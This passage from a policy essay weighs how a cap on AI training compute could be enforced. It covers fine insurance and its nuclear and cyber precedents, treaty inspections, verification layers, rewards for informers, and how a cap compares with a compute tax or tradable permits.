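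The members of a mutual that covered fines would also have mixed motives. Suppose ten developers formed one and D broke the cap. After the mutual had taken D's $200 million, the other nine would owe about $25 million each. They would have good reason to inspect D beforehand, but also to keep quiet if they discovered the violation after the run. Because they compete with D, it would be reluctant to show them its logs unless the mutual employed independent staff to read them.

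### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers would not cover a major accident alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 assigned liability clearly, made operators carry insurance and backed them with government money. Today each operator's own policy pays first, then a fund that all operators pay into after an accident, and then the government. Insurers responded to the Act by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those with worse ratings.

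Nuclear insurers had almost no loss data, yet they estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout also gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. It is hard to tell how much they deserve, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was supervising the same plants.

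The nuclear precedent supports using insurers as a second set of inspectors at declared data centres. It is weaker evidence about developers that hide their chips, because the roughly one hundred commercial reactors are in known places under one regulator. Nuclear insurance also covers accidents, so its record does not show whether insurers could stop an operator from deliberately breaking the rules.

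### The cyber precedent

Critics point to cyber insurance, which has been less successful. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand it, hoping that insurers would push companies to improve their security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this largely failed. Insurers sent clients long questionnaires but seldom checked the answers. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so improving security did little to lower a company’s premium. A surge in ransomware around 2020 caught insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have similar problems, because models change quickly, few insurers have the expertise to judge them and companies rarely publicise their failures.

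For a compute cap, a premium based on revenue would work like the flat premium in D's example. D would pay the same whether or not it planned an illegal run, and would keep its whole $300 million gain.

Trout replies that missing data is a problem with every new risk and that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, which they could not do with reactors. Cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as logging in with more than a password. Their premiums have also mostly been high enough to cover claims overall. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims. Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity because they rise with the size of a company's business. Such premiums could slow the industry as a whole but would do little to enforce a cap, because D's premium would reflect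 its lawful work and not the hidden run.

A cap removes one of the difficulties that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because an insurer would only need to judge whether a model's training had exceeded the compute limit, not whether the model was safe. In a declared data centre, it could do that with the same logs and spot checks as a regulator. But if D left its undeclared chips off the form, the insurer would be as poorly placed as a cyber insurer relying on a questionnaire.

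Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require audits and incident reports in advance. Trout agrees that disclosure rules are needed. After some cyberattacks, lawyers hired by insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer facing a $426 million fine would have an even stronger reason to restrict findings this way.

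### Harms that no insurer could pay for

Advocates of a cap fear disasters that would cost far more than any insurance policy would cover. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A developer facing damages on that scale would be unable to pay them in full even if it were insured.

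Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents Gabriel Weil's proposal to deal with this problem through punitive damages. A court would add damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose an AI system did $10 million of damage in a way that suggested a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The court could add $100 million for the risk of that disaster. In states that forbid insurance for punitive damages, the developer would have to pay this itself, which would avoid moral hazard but limit the deterrent to the value of its own assets.

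Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages might be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess the probabilities, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. Weil's remedy would also come too late, because a cap is meant to stop a dangerous model before any accident.

Trout would instead make the government the insurer. Every developer training above a set level of compute would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each run. The fee would depend on the run's compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and on the chance of disaster. An agency would estimate that chance by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that gives higher rewards for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If most of the others answer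 honestly, each person does best by being honest too. The agency could also leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. By contrast, the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to be more careful.

This programme would charge a fee for legal runs. It would not help to catch D, because D would pay no fee on a run it had not declared. The government also could not usefully insure its own fines, because it would be paying itself.

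Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested "apocalypse insurance", with premiums that depend on how a developer behaves. Since nobody could collect on such a policy after human extinction, the premium would have to deter developers in advance. If it were based on the same estimate of harm as the extinction bounties, it would be $82 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, enough to stop almost any developer. But no market could set the premium, because people who bet on extinction could never collect. A regulator would have to set it, by making much the same guess about the danger of large training runs as a legislature makes when it chooses a cap.

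### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have recently been withdrawing from AI risks. Older business policies often cover AI losses by default because they don't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further, excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

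New insurance products fill only part of the gap. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, AIUC up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. AIUC will insure only companies that meet its safety standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter, so at least one insurer already requires audits for AI cover.

The largest developers need far more cover. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The head of the insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

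D would have just as much trouble buying $426 million of cover. It would need nine policies of $50 million, and current products cover a model's mistakes but not its developer's decision to break the law. If Congress made cover for fines compulsory now, it could in effect ban small developers from training models. Trout warns against mandates that halt AI development because nobody will sell the insurance. Supporters of a very low cap might welcome that result, but they could get it more directly by refusing licences.

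Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as the cyber market did. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND outlines a federal programme to help the AI insurance market develop faster. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe, an industry fund would add tens of billions, and the government would backstop both.

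The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear operators. CSIS takes the idea seriously but recommends other steps, including a national database of AI incidents, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses and licences for private organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut adopted a voluntary version of the licences in June 2026 and will run a pilot from July 2027. Companies that pass verification will be able to use it as evidence in civil lawsuits, but the scheme does not require developers to buy insurance.

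## Do these tools work against governments?

Fines, rewards and compulsory insurance all depend on a government that wants to enforce the cap. If a government trains an illegal model itself, or shelters a company that does, no court will collect the fine and no regulator will make the developer buy insurance. An engineer who reports the training to foreign inspectors may go to prison for revealing state secrets.

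Any penalty then has to come from other governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists options such as breaking the agreement in return, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing military protection, or attacking the offender's data centres. These measures would also hurt the governments that used them, so ideally the threat alone would deter violations.

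Other governments would also have to decide whether to blame a company or the state that hosts it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report violations on their own territory, since a host should notice them before foreign inspectors do. If a host stayed silent, other governments could treat it as complicit.

### Developers that move abroad

If only some countries adopted a cap, Developer D could move to one that had not. Courts in its home country could seize any assets it left behind, but its new host country could refuse to enforce the fine.

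D would still need chips, and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell them to its host. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the treaty. This would take time to work, because a host that had already imported a thousand H100s would have enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. But AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a host that could neither buy nor make replacements would gradually lose the ability to train large models. China would be harder to cut off because it makes some AI chips of its own.

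D could also rent chips in another country over the internet. The United Nations advisory brief warns that this would get around checks that trace hardware shipments. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would be watching, and suggest banning these rentals if necessary.

Countries with a cap could also refuse to let D sell its model to their customers. If two-thirds of D's $300 million gain depended on those customers, D would keep only $100 million, which might not cover the cost of moving. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* points out that the United States already applies its anti-corruption law and its sanctions to conduct abroad, partly through the use of the dollar. Threats like these can deter a company that needs American customers or banks, but they would matter much less to a government that wanted the model for its own army.

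A country that adopted a cap alone would gain little time. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

### A treaty with inspectors

A treaty that almost every country joined would leave developers few places to avoid the cap. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts one that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two years later, Scher and colleagues published a full treaty text with detailed enforcement rules. Under their text, the United States and China would form the governing council, which other powers could join later, and a joint technical body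 would coordinate inspections.

Each member would have 120 days to place every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, but many owners of small clusters would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would also have to count broken chips as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so no government could hide chips by reporting them as broken.

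The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the team's own timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. In that time, a hundred H100s running at half speed could perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Monitors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, would not have to join as a state. Scher and colleagues note that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

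A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, however, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, so one country cannot block it alone. Even so, no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

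The same veto weakens the penalties. The council could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips, or call for sanctions, but neither founding member is likely to vote for sanctions against itself. The draft therefore also lets any member with credible evidence act alone as a last resort, by hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise.

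A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For more security, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Each government would then have to trust that its rival would never use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

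### Six layers of verification

Because governments can defeat any single check, Baker and colleagues looked for several that could work side by side. They reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six "layers". Each layer, if fully built, could check both that declared work was legal and that nobody was doing undeclared work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
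| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Governments may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work accounts for all the compute | Inspectors need a separate trusted cluster to re-run work |
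| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The layers are most useful if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation. If they were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a government that staffed a secret project with loyal people might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and its rival's informants together. If the three layers that depend on people always failed together, and so did the three that depend on devices, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 25%.

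Extra layers of checks also help only if they cover every way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. Six excellent checks on declared data centres would achieve little if a government could hide a site elsewhere.

The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues think governments could probably evade the other layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices needed do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure chip features would take two to five years to develop. Experts consulted for the United Nations brief disagreed more widely about hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic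 thought it was impossible.

The six layers also suit a high cap better than a low one. Baker and colleagues designed them to detect thousands of chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s at half speed would perform about 2×10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 20 times the lowest proposed cap.

### How much doubt to accept

Better technology would not settle how much checking is enough. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) recalls the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy.

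Neither figure, three visits a year or seven, came from a technical calculation. Each government was choosing how much uncertainty to accept. If seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

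A compute treaty could make the same compromise by covering only what outsiders can verify. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would need fewer intrusive visits than one of 10²⁴, because only very large, conspicuous sites could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a few months.

Daley argues that the problem is worse for AI because solving one part of it can aggravate another. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor may need data on a country's chips, their connections and their workloads. A rival could also use that data to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. If the two sides restrict the data to protect these secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance, which the treaty's domestic opponents can use to demand more access. AI tools that help monitors find violations also help them extract secrets, including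 from old records.

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how civilian uses complicate arms control. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall between the two, because large ones are as conspicuous as silos but one cluster can serve chatbot users, scientists and spies.

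Nuclear inspectors have mostly worked at sites that both sides already knew about. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, mainly to check declared weapons at declared bases. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020, during the pandemic, and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

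These are good precedents for monitoring declared data centres, but they are less informative about searching for hidden ones. The Scher draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, slightly more than New START's 18. That would be enough to check a dozen suspicious buildings of 10 megawatts or more, but if screening for small sites produced 10,000 false leads in one country, inspectors would need 500 years to visit them all.

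Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to accept a limit, but both would face fewer surprises. Their current agreements fall well short of this. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents it would cover (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). In November the two leaders also agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans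 in charge of military AI*).

### Informers in a rival country

Rewards are a much weaker incentive when the informer lives under the government that is breaking the rules. Money is of little use to someone in prison, and the police may also punish the informer's family. If each person on a secret 40-person state project had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 4%, compared with 70% for Developer D if each of its staff had a 3% chance. The state project would need about 1,000 people for the chance to reach 63%.

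Scher and colleagues therefore emphasize safety more than money. Treaty members would offer informers and their families asylum, travel documents and help with leaving, and punishing an informer would break the treaty. American law has precedents for this. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their close relatives, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

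Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. An engineer on a secret project may have no passport, and may not dare to report anything before leaving. A 23-day training run could finish before the engineer gets out. Asylum would be more useful against a long programme, whose former staff could describe it from abroad.

The draft treaty mentions incentives for informers but does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues note that governments could pay informers, but that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own country. If the US government offered Chinese engineers $20 million for reporting violations, China could reasonably call it espionage, restrict its researchers' travel and make the same offer to Americans. Both governments might then watch their scientists so closely that fewer reported anything. A rival could also plant false informers to use up the year's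 inspections or get its own inspectors into a military site.

Extinction Bounties is more optimistic, proposing that the United States could fine people anywhere in the world for dangerous AI work and pay whoever reports them. It argues that armed conflict over this policy is very unlikely because only a few thousand top researchers would be affected. But other governments may regard these researchers as strategic assets. A court could collect the fines only if the researchers travelled or kept money abroad. If the United States paid bounties without collecting the fines, a hostile government could stage violations and have its agents claim the money.

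Rewards would cause less trouble if the joint technical body paid them from a common fund, at the same rate for citizens of every member country. Governments could also limit rewards to reports about private companies, whose violations most states would have some interest in catching. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act resembles this approach because it would let non-citizens claim awards for reporting smuggled chips.

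### Would partial detection be enough?

No combination of these tools could guarantee that a government complies. The agreement might still hold, because a government that cheats risks losing what it gained from the agreement. Let B be the benefit of a successful secret run and L the loss if others discover it, whether from sanctions or from others resuming large training runs. If discovery also wipes out the benefit, the calculation is the same as for Developer D when it loses its gain, and cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches B / (B + L).

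A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a government if the loss from being caught equals the benefit of breaking the cap. A one-in-three chance is enough if the loss is twice the benefit, but the chance would have to reach 91% if the loss were only a tenth of the benefit.

Inspectors also have more time to find a secret programme if a government needs several training runs to build a useful lead. If they had a 10% chance of discovering the programme each month, they would have an 8% chance of catching a single 23-day run but a 72% chance of catching a year-long programme. They may do better at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run there.

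The opposing argument is that one successful violation might be decisive. The NPT is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues do not think the world could survive a similar record with superintelligence, since they believe one system could kill everyone. By that standard, a 72% chance of detection is far too low. They would reply that a government that shared this fear would have no reason to cheat, because B would be negative, but the treaty must also restrain governments that do not share it.

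Critics of arms control doubt that rivals would sign in good faith. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that states are investing so much in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Another passage published by NIPP, the think tank behind their paper, argues that treaties which count and cap weapons suit AI badly, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, energy and skilled people. It adds that China benefits by slowing everyone else while trying to speed up its own progress. This is a serious objection to unverified promises, but a weaker one to an agreement that would let American inspectors work inside Chinese data centres.

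Arms control has a mixed record. CNAS (2022), a Washington defence think tank, reports that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. One plausible reason is that armies lost little by giving up the lasers, whereas submarines and bombers promised a real advantage in war.

Large AI models could turn out to be more like submarines. Daley notes that some older arms-control agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality, which might not be possible in an AI race. If a government expects any lead to disappear within months, it loses little by accepting limits, and even moderate detection could deter it from cheating. If it thinks a lead would be permanent, the gain from cheating (B) becomes so large that no realistic inspection scheme could deter it, and the leading country would have little reason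 to sign.

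## How does an enforced cap compare with a price on compute or an open market?

Enforcing a cap would take inspectors, chip registries, rewards for reporting violations and financial guarantees, so a government has good reason to consider simpler options. It could leave developers free to train whatever they like (an open market). It could ban large runs and rely on public inspectors and fixed fines (a plain cap), or back the same ban with monitoring, rewards for insiders and compulsory guarantees (a backed cap). Or it could allow large runs but charge for them through a compute tax or permits that companies buy and trade.

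### The race in an open market

In an open market, a developer keeps most of what a larger model earns, while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose Developer D's larger model carried a 0.1% chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion. The expected harm to the public would be $1 billion. D would own $500 million after the run and could lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would be $500,000, against a gain of $300 million.

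D's rivals face the same choice. Suppose four evenly matched developers are competing for a market worth $10 billion to the winner, and one of them could raise its chance of winning from 25% to 40% by cutting its safety work, a gain worth $1.5 billion. If all four cut their safety work, each would be back at 25%, and the public would face all the added risk. The four might well prefer a rule that bound everyone, but none gains by holding back alone.

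Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic told investors in October that it had postponed a large training run, and on 30 November it put the delay at six weeks or more. Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping an earlier model, Mythos, from release between February and June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. The commentary points out that outsiders cannot check the length of the training delay because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, as quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*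 (2026).

### How the price of compute affects spending on safety

A tax would make compute more expensive for every developer at once. To find out whether that would make a race safer, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of one. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (x) and safety (y). The results are

P = B·xᵝ and S = A·yᵅ / Pᶿ.

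P is the performance of the developer's system. S is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so S = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. B and A measure how productively the developer uses compute, while β and α measure how fast performance and safety, respectively, improve as it uses more. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

In the model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. The developers choose at the same time, and each knows how productive the others are. In one version any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

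When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, performance grows by a factor of cᵝ and the odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θβ is larger than α, spending more on both makes the system less safe, because the extra performance lowers the odds of safety more than the extra safety work raises them. A higher price makes developers buy less of both, so the system becomes safer.

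Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute without changing the split. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 to about 7.6, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 11.7%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7 and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5%, so a tax on compute would make the race more dangerous.

Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced AI. Advocates of a cap believe θ is high because they expect more capable systems to be much harder to control. Jensen and colleagues found little research on how safety improves with compute. They give one possible example of a low θ, language models trained to be harmless, which improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful. θ is also low where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would.

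A government or a cloud provider could also subsidise some developers. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the sponsor wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If developers also valued performance for its own sake, the winner might keep using compute to improve it.

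Smaller subsidies can do harm. In one example, a developer is twice as productive as its rival, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. The best policy was to subsidise nobody when safety became much harder to achieve as performance rose. Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer was reliably better only if the rival thought safety was very easy to achieve.

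These results come from calculations at many chosen values, not mathematical proofs. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, or cheat. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, concludes that changing prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and that tying a subsidy or tax to a developer's conduct would probably work much better.

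*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises the team's follow-up, which compares three options for a sponsor: subsidise only safety research, subsidise developers whose plans pass a safety audit, or penalise developers that fail one. Audit-based subsidies and penalties could be significantly more cost-effective than subsidies for safety research. A cap with a fine resembles the penalty, except that inspectors measure compute instead of safety. The team adds that developers might welcome severe penalties, because each could then hold back without expecting its rivals to race ahead.

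### A price or a limit?

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines when a regulator should put a price on a harmful activity and when it should limit the amount. Either method could produce the same result if the regulator knew exactly what cutting back would cost firms, but in practice it has to guess. With a limit, the regulator knows how much of the activity there will be, but complying may cost firms far more than it expected. If it sets a price instead, firms will spend no more than that price to avoid each unit of the activity, but they may continue with much more of it than the regulator intended.

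Whether a price or a cap is better depends on how quickly the harm from compute grows compared with the cost of cutting back. A price is better if each extra unit does about as much harm as the last, because using more than expected then does little additional damage. A cap is better if harm rises steeply past some point, because exceeding that point does severe damage. Large training runs would therefore call for a cap if models become uncontrollable above some scale.

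A price on compute could fail to deter large training runs. Suppose Developer D plans to train a model with 2×10²⁴ FLOP on a thousand H100s, twice the lowest proposed cap. A tax that doubled the price of chips would cost D another $31 million, about a tenth of its gain. To deter D, the tax on the run would have to be $300 million. If the tax applied only to compute above 10²⁴ FLOP and the chips ran at half speed, that would be $540 per H100-hour, compared with a rental price of about $2. At the same rate, a developer that expected to gain $5 billion from a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would pay $2.7 billion and go ahead.

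Nobody knows where the dangerous point is, which weakens the case for a cap because the expected harm rises gradually with compute. Suppose the point is equally likely to lie in each of the three tenfold steps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Each step then adds a one-third chance of disaster. But even if the disaster would cost only $1 trillion, a tax that matched the expected harm would be about $333 billion per step. No developer could pay that, so the tax would work as a ban.

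Tradable permits also limit only the total amount of compute. That works for most pollution, where damage is proportional to the total and it matters little which factory emits it, but advocates of a cap fear single large runs. If a government issued permits for 10²⁴ FLOP to each of a thousand companies, one buyer could collect them all and train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. A permit scheme would therefore also need a ceiling on each run, which inspectors would have to enforce like any other cap.

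An auction also gives permits to the developers that expect to earn the most, who may be the ones that worry least about accidents. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a similar result for taxes. When developers disagree about the risk, a tax set for the average developer does not deter one that underestimates its own chance of causing harm.

Most existing proposals for pricing AI do not aim to limit training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit on the compute used to serve consumers, with tradable allowances, to encourage efficiency. It excludes training because it considers a blanket cap harsh, unrealistic and harmful to research. Such a scheme could free chips for training. *Position* (2026) argues against a tax on FLOP because a developer that halves the operations needed for the same output also halves its tax. It prefers a tax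 on tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, but that tax would not apply to a model still in training.

The permits in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" come closer to a cap. The United States, China and other countries would limit the total number of chips and robots that companies may build, auction the permits, and share the revenue among citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything. A small group would still own the chips.

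A tax on chips would be easy to collect, since few companies make them, and the government would not need to know how the chips were used. But it would raise the cost of serving customers and modelling the climate as much as the cost of a dangerous run. A tax on large runs alone would avoid that, but inspectors would have to measure every large run and find undeclared chips, because developers could avoid the tax by hiding their runs.

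### The four arrangements compared

A plain cap can unintentionally become a price. If the authorities collect a fixed fine and let the developer keep its model, the fine is the price of the model. D would have good reason to pay the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 and carry on. If the chance of punishment were 33%, even a penalty that took everything D owned would not deter it.

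Backing a cap with rewards, inspections and bonds raises the chance of punishment and the amount the government can collect. If rewards brought the chance of punishment to 70%, D would expect to lose $50 million by breaking the cap. If D's staff were equally likely to be loyal or disaffected, the chance would be only 54%, and D would expect to gain $30 million. Adding inspectors with a separate 20% chance of finding the run would raise the chance of punishment from 54% to 63%, and D would expect to lose $16 million. A bond that put another $226 million of D's investors' money at risk would lower the chance of punishment needed to deter D and its backers from 60% to 41%.

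These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why the tools work better together than alone. Rewards work best when many people know about a run, power meters when the chips are in a declared building, and bonds when the developer is too poor to pay its fine. A developer with a small, loyal team, undeclared chips and no need to show anyone its bond could still escape all of them.

| | What pays for the developer | What the regulator must know | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
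|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Getting ahead of rivals with a more capable model | Nothing | The public, which bears most of the risk | Developers cut safety work to keep up |
| Plain cap | Obeying, if the expected fine exceeds the gain | The size of each large run and the location of the chips | Taxpayers fund inspectors; developers and customers give up larger models | Rich developers treat the fine as a fee, and poor ones cannot pay it |
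| Backed cap | Obeying and being able to prove it | The same facts, though insiders, auditors and guarantors supply some of them | Developers pay for audits and guarantees and pass some of the cost to customers | Small loyal teams and undeclared chips escape notice |
| Price on compute | Using less compute, or paying to use more | How much compute each developer uses, what it expects to gain and how much harm it may do | Developers and their customers, while the government gains revenue | Developers with the most to gain pay and go ahead |

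A price has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that the market price of a permit would reveal to the regulator what developers would pay for a larger run, whereas under a cap they have an incentive to exaggerate what compliance costs them. Governments could combine the two by charging for permitted runs and forbidding those above a ceiling.

### Does a compute cap limit the right thing?

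All these comparisons assume that compute is a good measure of the danger. In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that compute is a poorer measure than outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. These included some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs to recent gains.

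The figure includes post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which calls the figure bad news for international agreements based on verifying compute. Another forum user replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed at least ten times the compute used for most of the year's Claude models.

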